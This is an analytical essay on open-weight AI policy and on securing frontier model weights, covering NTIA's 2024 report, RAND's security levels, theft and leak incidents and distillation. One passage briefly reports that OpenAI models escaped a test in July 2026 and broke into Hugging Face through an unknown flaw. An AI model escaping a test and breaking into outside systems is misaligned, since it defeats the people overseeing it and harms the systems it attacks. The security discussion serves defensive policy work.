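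His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build better models than the United States and use them for war or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so he considers open weights irrelevant to this threat. He wants to limit its access to chips and stop its companies from distilling American models on a large scale. His other fear, misuse by attackers, does concern open weights, because developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models, since a ban on legitimate businesses is unlikely to stop terrorists.

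Amodei would instead require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wants to settle such questions by testing. He also mentions new training methods that might make open models safer.

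Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open competitors faced delays. Amodei denies that this is his aim, and his opposition to a ban on Chinese models makes the denial somewhat more credible. He also does not say what should happen when a model fails a test, which is a larger gap in his proposal. A company can fix a closed model's safeguards, restrict who can use it and test it again. If an open model fails because of knowledge stored in its weights, the developer must remove the knowledge or keep the weights private. Compulsory testing with a pass mark would therefore bar some models from open release, which is roughly what Seger and her co-authors recommended in 2023.

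Amodei acknowledges that the tests would have to be global to work, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Without that cooperation, a compulsory American test could hold back an open model from Meta while anyone could still download a Chinese model with the same abilities from a server abroad.

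## The case for open release, and why NTIA chose to monitor

The best-known defence of open weights is *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He predicted that AI would develop as operating systems had. Large companies once sold rival closed versions of Unix. Linux, a free alternative that anyone could modify, began as the cheaper choice and became the standard for cloud computing.

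Zuckerberg wrote that businesses want to train a model on their own data, keep that data private and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its terms. He estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines would cost about half as much as using a closed model such as GPT-4o.

Meta had its own reasons for releasing its models openly. It earns its money from advertising, so giving away a model cost it few sales and hurt competitors who sold access to theirs. Zuckerberg also resented Apple's control over what Meta could offer on iPhones, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Meta's licence still required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so Meta could refuse its largest rivals.

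Zuckerberg argued that outsiders would catch accidental harms because they could examine the model. He expected governments and large institutions to hold deliberate attackers in check because they would have similar models and far more computing power. This is plausible for fraud or hacking, where a defender can run the same model on more machines, but much less convincing for biological weapons, because extra computing power does not get a vaccine to everyone in time.

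He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies were skilled, the weights would fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies were poorly prepared to stop a theft. If every developer kept its weights private, he wrote, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best models, while startups and universities would not. The argument about theft is reasonable for a state with a capable intelligence service, but poor security is also a reason to improve security. And a state that steals a model has good reason to keep the file to itself, whereas publication also gives it to criminals who could never have stolen it.

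In July 2025 Zuckerberg became more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

### Benefits and their limits

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes its own models, were also prominent supporters of openness. Researchers from both helped write the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, along with academics and employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, but the paper qualifies almost every benefit it lists.

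Open weights can help startups compete by sparing them the expense of training a model. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices in February 2024. But open weights do little to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA's July 2024 report to the President, notes that Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips that year. By comparison, a proposed national computing resource for researchers was to cost $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA warned that a long list of downloadable models could make the industry look more competitive than it was.

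Open weights also help outside researchers. Some research requires a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a team that used one to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. But tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data, which most open developers keep private.

Security teams, like hospitals, value open models for privacy, because the records of an attack are sensitive too. They can also adapt the models to their own systems. NTIA accepted this benefit but added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

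Kapoor and colleagues also worried about thousands of products depending on the same model and sharing its flaws. They compared this to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that exposed vast numbers of computers because so many used similar processors. Open models give developers more alternatives, but NTIA pointed out that a very popular open model could create the same problem.

### The marginal-risk framework

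Kapoor and colleagues thought much of the argument about the danger of open models was confused because people were comparing the models with different baselines. They proposed measuring marginal risk, the danger that an open release adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. A model that explains how a virus spreads, for example, adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

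They adapted their six-step method from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. They applied it to the case of attackers who use a model to search software for flaws automatically.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who the attackers are, what resources they have and what they would do. Here they range from lone hackers to governments.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
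3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything. They run the same search tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In February 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model for this purpose. A closed developer could watch its users, but might not be able to tell an attacker from a security engineer, since both would ask the model to find flaws.
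5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Language models could help here too. One study had used them to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files did.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

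They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. The sixth step shows what could change that conclusion, and the last assumption now looks much less safe. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face. Those models were closed, but an open model with the same skill would raise the same concern, and its developer would not be able to switch it off.

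The framework can also support arguments against open release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk, because fine-tuning an open image model to depict a particular person took far less skill than editing photographs. Many such models ran on an iPhone or a laptop, so it was too late to contain them.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. One of the six was the 2023 paper by Seger and her co-authors. Kapoor and colleagues found that its discussion of cyberattacks neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of a marginal one. They stressed that the gaps did not make a study wrong, but meant it could not show on its own that open models had increased the danger.

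The framework's inventors acknowledged that it has gaps. It covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and it cannot settle whether to release a model because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits.

Comparing each new model only with those already available can also hide the combined effect of many releases. Suppose that ten successive releases each increase the number of people capable of some attack by a tenth. No single release looks decisive, but by the end about 2.6 times as many people can carry out the attack. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute another one.

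### NTIA's inquiry

NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024, the day before the date on Kapoor and colleagues' paper. It received 332 responses and held two public events. Most commenters who discussed the method agreed that NTIA should study marginal risk, and the agency took its definition of the term largely from the paper.

NTIA applied a stricter test than the paper's. To count as marginal, a risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, smaller AI models and other technology. If the proposed remedy was to restrict weights, the risk also had to exceed that of open models already released, because a ban could not recall them. The agency admitted that few risks could be measured this way.

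NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought that phishing might be the most significant cyber threat in the near term. It could not say how much American open models helped foreign armies.

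NTIA was much more definite about sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. It said that open models had increased the danger beyond that of closed models and older tools, and that the police and websites could not keep up with the volume. But this evidence, NTIA's best evidence of harm, was about models too small to fall under its instructions. Biden's order had asked about models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 860 million.

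The agency weighed three policies.

| Policy | What it could involve | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights | Bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release | Keeps dangerous models from attackers and rival states | Slows research and may drive developers abroad |
| Monitor | Testing, audits and research, with power to act later | Lets the government target specific risks | Expensive for the government and a burden on companies |
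| Accept or promote openness | No intervention, or subsidies and favourable purchasing rules | Least regulation and most innovation | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce the risks |

NTIA chose to monitor because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out permanently. Evidence about the benefits was also incomplete, so NTIA's decision depended on its starting presumption. It followed what it called longstanding American policy in favour of wide access to digital technology, and it wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government imposed the heaviest restrictions. Seger and her co-authors had put more of the burden on the developer, at least for highly capable models.

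### What the government was to watch

NTIA told the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

Officials would collect evidence by funding research, giving outside researchers access to models and setting standards for audits. NTIA was willing to make audits compulsory for some closed models, even though its report was about open ones. It thought open models would probably match the abilities of the best closed models within months or years, so the government could use closed models to anticipate what anyone would soon be able to download.

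NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the delay between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. If a closed model became able to guide an amateur through making a weapon, the government would have until an open model could do the same to decide how to respond. Officials could estimate the delay by giving open and closed models the same difficult tasks year after year.

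For each danger, the government would also keep a file of indicators, thresholds and possible responses. In NTIA's example, a model helps someone build a weapon. Specialists would test how much education a person needed to succeed with the model's help, and how hard the materials were to buy. Their findings would lead to a set of options.

| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
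|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | no action |
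| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | no action | no action |

"Models" means restricting certain open weights and access to similar closed models. "Materials" means controlling the weapon's ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling what data customers may use to retrain a closed model. For example, if someone with a master's degree could build the weapon from ingredients that a specialist sold without legal limits, the government would consider restricting the models or the ingredients.

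The example shows why NTIA did not treat a ban on weights as the automatic response. A law restricting the sale of a chemical also stops people who never used AI, and better email filters would catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. But NTIA presented the grid only as an illustration of how officials might decide. It left the thresholds to specialists in each field and did not name one agency to run the whole system.

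NTIA also acknowledged that the United States did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. The agency has no weapons laboratory, and its advice came with no budget.

AISI came closest to doing the monitoring NTIA recommended. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a month after NTIA's report, gave it early access to the kind of closed models that NTIA wanted to use as a warning of what open models might soon do. Its successor, CAISI, later compared Chinese open models with American ones, which helps to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. But no public record shows an agency adopting NTIA's full system, including thresholds that would lead it to consider restrictions.

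### Missing evidence and permanent releases

A lack of evidence of danger is usually a weak reason to do something irreversible. Finding no danger is much more reassuring after a thorough search than after a cursory one. The search in 2024 was closer to cursory, since Kapoor and colleagues had found most of the existing research incomplete.

NTIA answered that a ban would itself limit what the country could learn about open models. Researchers learn about these models by examining their internals, and a ban on publishing them would stop much of that work. Monitoring would also preserve the option of restricting later models, although the government could not recall those already released.

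This is a good answer for the models of 2024. GPT-4 had been on sale for 16 months when Meta released a model of similar ability, and people had regularly got around GPT-4's safeguards without causing a known catastrophe. That record was imperfect evidence, since OpenAI could close the accounts of people who misused its model, which the developer of an open model can't do. Still, officials could learn something from it about what might happen when millions of people used a model of that ability.

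The answer is weaker for later models, and NTIA nearly admitted this. It wrote that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Unless monitoring improved, the government might find proof only after a model's release that it should have restricted the model. The agency also said it could not yet discuss in any depth the risk of AI escaping human control, a danger named in Biden's order.

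Monitoring then depends on whether the government can act within the runway, which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 suggest is about 16 months. NTIA took nine months from the signing of Biden's order to produce its recommendation. That would have left seven months to pass a law, write rules and deal with lawsuits, and Congress rarely works that fast. To rely on monitoring, the government would have needed legal powers, and thresholds for using them, in place beforehand. NTIA asked for the thresholds but barely examined the legal powers.

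NTIA also acknowledged that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not impose similar restrictions.

### Whether weights are protected speech

Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects a developer's right to publish weights, as some courts had held for software. NTIA did not try to settle the question. It suggested that restrictions might be based on export-control law or a new act of Congress, and said that any such plan would need constitutional analysis.

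The first software cases concerned encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption programs, and it treated posting one online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

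Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code does, because a programmer can read code, but nobody can read 405 billion numbers and learn what the author meant. A developer could reply that weights are a scientific result, that researchers study them, and that they produce language. No court has yet had to choose between these views in a case about a ban on publication.

Even if weights count as speech, the government could restrict them in some cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A restriction of this kind must serve a substantial public interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. The evidence on marginal risk would therefore matter in court, and in 2024 a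 developer could have cited NTIA's finding that the evidence did not justify restrictions in its defense.

Judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop a publication in advance. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it abandoned the case once similar information appeared elsewhere. The government could face the same difficulty if it tried to block the open release of an American model while a comparable foreign one was free to download.

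Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because a court could strike down a system without them. The law on film censorship suggests what the protections might be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go to court if they wanted to ban a film. An AI regulator could decide quickly only if it had its tests ready before a developer applied. Meeting the burden of proof would be harder, since the regulator would often be predicting harm.

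### From monitoring to promotion

Trump's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, moved federal policy towards NTIA's third option. Under the plan, developers would choose between open and closed release, and the government would create a supportive environment for open models. One reason was that American open models could become a global standard, a benefit NTIA had also identified. NTIA would bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. CAISI was still to test frontier models for threats to national security.

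A year later, supporters of open weights feared that the federal government was changing its position. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, whom it accused of stealing American technology. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress also proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, a requirement that developers of open models would have no obvious way to meet.

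On 22 July 2026 more than 200 startups wrote to Trump's science adviser and the commerce secretary, warning that limits on foreign models would weaken young companies and strengthen the largest ones. *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, in The Indian Express, describes this letter and the better-known one that followed two days later, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Twenty-five companies signed the second letter at first. The list had grown to 77 by 27 July and closed with more than 270, according to Microsoft.

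The July letter repeats much of Zuckerberg's case, including the comparison with open-source software. It puts more weight on cost, arguing that a business should save the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. It calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure", because a breach or hidden fault in one could affect everyone who relies on it. The signatories wanted the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to pay for shared data and testing tools. They also asked it not to treat all distillation as theft.

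IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) lists OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, among the letter's signatories, although its introduction describes OpenAI as lobbying for more restrictions. Signing committed the companies to very little, since the letter did not ask anyone to publish a model. Nvidia had a plainer interest, because businesses that run their own models need chips. Axios reports that Nvidia also argued that defenders respond too slowly when they cannot run and adapt advanced AI themselves. Hugging Face had given this argument some support that week when it said it had turned to a Chinese open model during the attack because closed models restricted security work.

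The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies. It asks for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is sensible for faults that a developer can correct, but for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, it has the same weakness as NTIA's approach in 2024, because the harm might be demonstrated only after the release. The signatories opposed "premature" restrictions but did not say what evidence would make a restriction timely.

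The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to Congress in December 2026. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports the group's claim that companies across many industries already benefit from open models, including through lower costs. If that is right, restricting new releases would cost businesses more now than in 2024. NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting releases while it gathered evidence, but businesses were building products that depended on the government never doing so.

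## Could the laboratories keep their weights from being stolen?

A developer that keeps its weights private also has to stop thieves from copying them. Mark Zuckerberg doubted that most technology companies could stop Chinese spies from doing this, and Leopold Aschenbrenner thought the government would have to do it for them. In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a more systematic account of what a company would have to do to stop each kind of thief.

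### How RAND made its study

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, and the rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, government documents and accounts of past break-ins.

RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" divides attackers into five classes by skill, money and infrastructure. The weakest are amateurs, and the strongest are the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. The report also lists 38 ways an attacker might get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer security, such as out-of-date software, stolen passwords, faulty access controls and forgotten copies of a file. The other five cover weaknesses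 specific to AI systems, eavesdropping, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and employees whom a spy has bribed, threatened or planted.

RAND listed an attack method if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it against an average technology company. If a method scored above 1 for a class, RAND put a defence against it in the security level for that class. Probably only states could carry out eight of the 38 methods, so a company that had prepared only for criminals might have no defence against them.

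The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but not about states. Some thought measures that stop criminals would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND's scores for states are therefore rough averages of very different opinions. RAND warned that the scores might also be too low, because most state operations never become public.

### The five security levels

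Each of RAND's levels includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, basic encryption, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a watch on every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly limited access to the weights, background checks, expert teams that try to break in |
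| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Weights on isolated machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL3 requires two independent layers, meaning that each should hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if either one fails.

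The step from SL2 to SL3 is large because SL2 does not protect against a company's own staff. At SL3 the security team must have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a laboratory with 1,000 employees would need 50. Some of the experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let researchers run experiments on the weights through a restricted program that makes the file hard to copy.

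The experts agreed much more about confidential computing. With this technology, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that runs approved code and releases only the model's answers. Someone who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. In 2024 the technology was still immature on the chips that run AI models, and it did not protect those chips against physical tampering.

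RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. Some of the work would take years, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to finish it. RAND did not rate individual laboratories, so its study does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, had reached SL2 or SL3.

### Why limits on outgoing data matter

A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B shows what the hardware limits at SL4 are for. At two bytes per weight, the file is 810 gigabytes, or 6.48 trillion bits. If an intruder got past the other defences and started sending the file out over the network, the time needed would depend on how much data the connection could carry.

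| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 810 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 75 days |
| 5 per cent of the file's size per year | 20 years |

At the first speed, the whole theft could happen in the middle of the night. At the second, the security team would have more than two months to notice it. The third limit is RAND's example for SL4, though RAND says that setting the right figure needs more research. A thief might also settle for a compressed copy. Meta published a version of this model that stores each weight in one byte, and stealing a copy of that size would halve all three times. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful copy.

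The limit has to be in the hardware, for example in a cable that cannot carry more data, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit. It does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so RAND combines it with guards, locked rooms and a ban on personal devices.

These limits are expensive for a company that sells access to its model. Five per cent of 810 gigabytes a year is about 1,300 bytes a second, or roughly 300 tokens of text. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second, the machines behind that limit can serve six customers at a time. RAND would allow a company to keep copies in many separate setups, each with its own limit, but a popular chatbot would need an enormous number of them. The limits are practical for an unreleased model used by only a few hundred researchers, but much less so for a product with millions of users. This may be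 why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits.

### What the known incidents show

The two best-known security failures at frontier laboratories did not involve the theft of a frontier model's weights, as far as anyone has disclosed.

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the break-in on 4 July 2024.

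If the executives were right about the intruder, someone with far fewer resources than a state got into a place where researchers described their methods. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the intruder tried to reach the weights, so the break-in is poor evidence about their security. It is better evidence about disclosure, because OpenAI judged for itself whether the break-in mattered to national security, and the public learned of it roughly fifteen months after the staff did. Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and said that his security concerns were not the reason.

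The other case concerned Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on software for the company's AI data centres. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Google discovered most of the copying in December 2023, and prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

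Ding already had permission to use Google's network, so he did not have to break in. RAND's levels do not address theft by insiders until SL3. Google's security team is one of the most experienced in the industry, yet it took more than a year and a half to notice what he had been doing. But documents like the ones he took are harder to guard than weights.

Weights have leaked as well. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the public permanently gained access to one of the most capable models of its time. One was Meta's first LLaMA model. The other came from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had given the customer that copy, so its own defences could not have prevented the leak. A laboratory that places its model with cloud companies, customers or government agencies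 takes a similar risk.

No theft of frontier weights is known, but this is only weak evidence that the laboratories' security was good. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

### The federal response in 2024

The government mostly gave advice. On 15 April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advised organisations to harden the interfaces to the weights, store the weights in an isolated place and add hardware protection where feasible. RAND recommended similar measures a month later. But the agencies wrote mainly for defence contractors and operators of national security systems who were running models that others had built, so their advice helps protect customers' copies of the weights more than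 the laboratories' originals.

In June OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board and to the board's safety and security committee. He had led both the NSA and the armed forces' Cyber Command until February, so he knew how states break into networks and how hard it is to stop them. RAND recommends that security teams include people with such experience from SL3 upwards. A director can press a company to spend more on security but does not run its defences. OpenAI did not say which security level it meant to reach. Some privacy advocates objected to his appointment because of the NSA's history of surveillance.

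NIST's July draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models included managing the risk of model theft among its seven objectives, because a stolen model could be misused. The guidance was voluntary, and Biden's reporting rules did not set a minimum level of security.

Section 3.2 of NSM-25, which the White House published in October, deals with espionage. Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI and use it for their own security. He listed the methods these states had used in other fields, including research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking. He introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for things that would greatly lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using powerful AI. Weights clearly fit this description, and some training code might too.

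Biden gave three instructions:

- By 22 January 2025, the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities, so that spy agencies would get better at detecting threats to American AI.
- By 22 April 2025, the intelligence office had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the likeliest ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to reduce those risks as far as the law allowed.
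- The committee that reviews foreign investment had to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign investor access to training techniques, critical technical artifacts or similar secrets.

The third instruction closed a route that no computer defence can block, because an investor can ask to see how the company works. The laboratories badly lacked specific warnings of who was trying to get in and how, and the first two instructions could have provided them. But Biden promised companies help only "as necessary" and did not require them to reach any level of security, so even a company that received an alarming intelligence report would still have been free to decide what to spend on defence.

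### What the laboratories claim in 2026

Some laboratories now describe their security in terms of the attackers it should stop. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability a model might acquire. xAI claimed the same year that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing, which is roughly the aim of SL3.

Anthropic expects its current measures to leave its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It says it cannot promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, and that the world's best-resourced attackers may at some point target it. It has set itself a deadline of 1 July 2027 to complete most of a long list of improvements. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. The models might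 therefore become a much more attractive target for states several months before the improvements are due.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the new policy recommends SL4 to the whole industry, with protection even against a company's own chief executive. Anthropic's argument is a reasonable account of the competitive pressure on one company, but it also means that Anthropic, which has made some of the most detailed public commitments on security, does not commit to reaching SL4 alone.

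Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removes details from the public version of its security plans to avoid helping attackers, and shows the full version to its employees, its board and the trust that helps to oversee it, all of whom belong to the company or have a formal role in it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also provides for external review of the company's risk reports. A reviewer can find gaps in a report's reasoning, but someone has to test the security itself to find weaknesses in it.

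*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique from November 2025, argues that Anthropic could probably not withstand a determined spying effort by one of the companies that host its models. Anthropic runs its models on those companies' machines, so its weights can be no safer than the companies make them. The critique bases its conclusion on how cloud computing works and does not report an actual theft. Whether Anthropic is breaking its commitments also depends on definitions, because it does not claim to stop the most sophisticated insiders, and a manager at a cloud company might count as one. But any laboratory that rents its computers depends on its hosts' security in the same way, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4.

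Suppliers caused a smaller failure in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. They could query the model but did not obtain its weights. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic began investigating after an outside tip. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, since OpenAI had kept quiet about its own 2023 break-in.

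### Turning SL5 into a standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of security specialists founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

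They would put the laboratory's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved software. Hardware would limit the data leaving an enclave, as in RAND's SL4. Anything over the limit would have to travel on an encrypted drive. This might make it impossible to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data throughout training.

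The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff, because a laboratory has to plan these years ahead. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor to protect the model, and their security design does not cover physical attacks. If the laboratories want better chips in 2029, they have to persuade manufacturers to start designing them now. The draft also proposes five grades of staff vetting, the strictest for people who may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government. NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, provides for security partnerships that might fill part of this gap.

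An isolated network suits a model that a laboratory uses for its own research, which is the main use the draft addresses, but not a model that has to answer customers over the internet. A laboratory could therefore reach SL5 for its newest model and lose much of that protection when it offered the model to customers. Even for internal use, Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible within the next year or two. The draft acknowledges contributions from security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI but notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

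Federal standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, more than two years after RAND's study, the government was still drafting its basic security advice. NIST scheduled talks for a workshop that month on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework by CAISI, the successor to AISI. Four days after the workshop, NIST released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, with comments due by 25 September. The legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) traces the draft to Trump's AI Action Plan, which had called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

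### Research methods and distillation

A rival that cannot get the weights may be able to steal the methods that produced them. RAND extended its study to these methods in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, in which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways to steal them and propose five security levels to match. Their experts rated the routes that rely on people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, since a researcher can give away an idea in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

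Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up the knowledge, so that few people know the whole of an important method and few machines hold it. The first two levels are good office practice. The third adds formal document classification and programmes to detect disloyal staff, and they think companies could probably start on this level now. At the top two levels, researchers would work in shielded buildings and accept limits on travel and communication, and the company might need the government's help. Each organisation would decide which methods to protect this way. The burden is greater than for protecting weights, because the restrictions limit ordinary conversation between colleagues, which is how much research gets done.

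The OpenAI and Google cases fit this analysis, because both thieves took technical knowledge and neither is known to have taken a model. If this pattern is typical, a laboratory that protects its weights very well could still lose much of its lead.

A rival can get around weight security without a break-in through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot verify the figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. By September Anthropic's threat report included a case of illicit distillation involving a model from Anthropic's most capable class.

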